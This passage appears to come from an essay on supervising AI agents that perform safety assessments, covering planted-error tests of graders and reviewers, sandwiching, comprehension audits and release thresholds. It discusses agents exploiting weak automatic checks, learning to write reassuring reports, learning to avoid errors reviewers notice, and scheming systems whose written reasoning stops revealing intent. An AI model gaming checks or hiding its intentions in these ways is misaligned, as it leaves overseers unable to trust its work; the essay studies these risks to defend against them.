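Direct comparisons need no rubric and can capture preferences that nobody can put into words, so they are the best choice for the story. They are a poor choice for the final safety assessment, because the raters can't see the outcome and may share the same errors.

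Checkable results don't depend on what raters find convincing, but agents can exploit weak checks. Before using a task, FrontierCode's maintainers tried to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. They also wrote a different valid solution to see whether the grader would reject it. A developer can run both tests on any automatic check, and should repeat them with the trained agent, which may find weaknesses that people missed.

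Assisted raters suit work such as judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike recommends testing the assistance with planted flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries. Researchers know which answers they changed, so they can tell whether the assistant helps, even when nobody knows the full answer. A listener objected that raters might notice that someone had altered the text. Researchers could guard against this by making harmless changes to the other answers.

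Training on easier tasks means that nobody has to judge the hard one during training. For the safety assessment, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it can then design good new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that the developer can't tell whether this has worked without a way to judge the new tests. They also think that a model's success at a fuzzy task like writing is weak evidence that its skills will carry over, because people can supervise writing fairly well and developers have trained models on similar tasks. Leike similarly compares relying on generalisation without checking the results to "flying blind", and wants people to judge a random sample of an agent's work even after release.

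### How to supervise the safety assessment

The parts of the third task need different kinds of supervision, because no single kind is adequate for the whole task. Programs can check the code and the statistics, and assisted raters can judge what each experiment shows. Approval of the final estimate shouldn't be a training signal, because it would teach the agent to write reassuring reports.

The company can test an agent on questions whose answers the company already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that were finished after the agent's training data ends, so the agent can't have read the results. The agent receives the early notes and experiments, and the company compares its conclusions with what the researchers found. They also suggest a version of Cotra's sandwiching, in which non-experts review the agent's work with different kinds of help and the experts'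 answers stay hidden until the end. An agent or review process that fails these tests shouldn't produce the real assessment. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because past projects did not involve a system as capable as the new one.

Planted errors test the reviewers as well as the agent, and they give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose the company plants 40 errors in the research behind an assessment, and reviewers find 28 of them (70%), along with 35 errors that nobody planted. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were about 50 of them, and about 15 remain. If the agent has learned to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, the remaining ones are probably harder to find than the planted ones, so 15 is likely too low. At least one planted error should be a false assumption shared by several papers. Reviewers who check each paper separately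 may miss it, and the company will then be far too confident in the estimate.

Reviewers can't find errors in work they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has risen while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. It also cites Anthropic's figure that, by August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that the model did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised it and approved the result.

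Their remedy is an oral examination. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. They must deeply understand its design and what the code does, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain the model's internal workings beyond what experts in the field generally know. One person doesn't have to understand everything, but someone on the team must understand each important part. If the team fails, it stops work on that part, and on any release that depends on it, until it passes. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, such as withdrawing releases.

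This is still a proposal, and an audit can't establish that the work is correct, because a team could explain all ten papers perfectly while believing the same false theory. But an audit can show that the team approved work it didn't understand, which counting approvals can't. It may also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions did more to verify them.

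Misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in the reasoning they write before answering. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods tested on today's models may not work on more capable ones, so written reasoning may become less reliable evidence.

The company should decide in advance which results would stop a release. It might require that reviewers find at least 90% of the planted errors, including the shared assumption, and that the estimated risk stays acceptable when assessors count all studies based on one theory as a single study. Under the second rule, the ten papers in the example would leave at least a 20% chance that the system is scheming (odds of at most 4 to 1 against). No company should release a system with that much risk. It would need evidence that doesn't depend on the same theory, and more papers from the same agents might not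 provide it.
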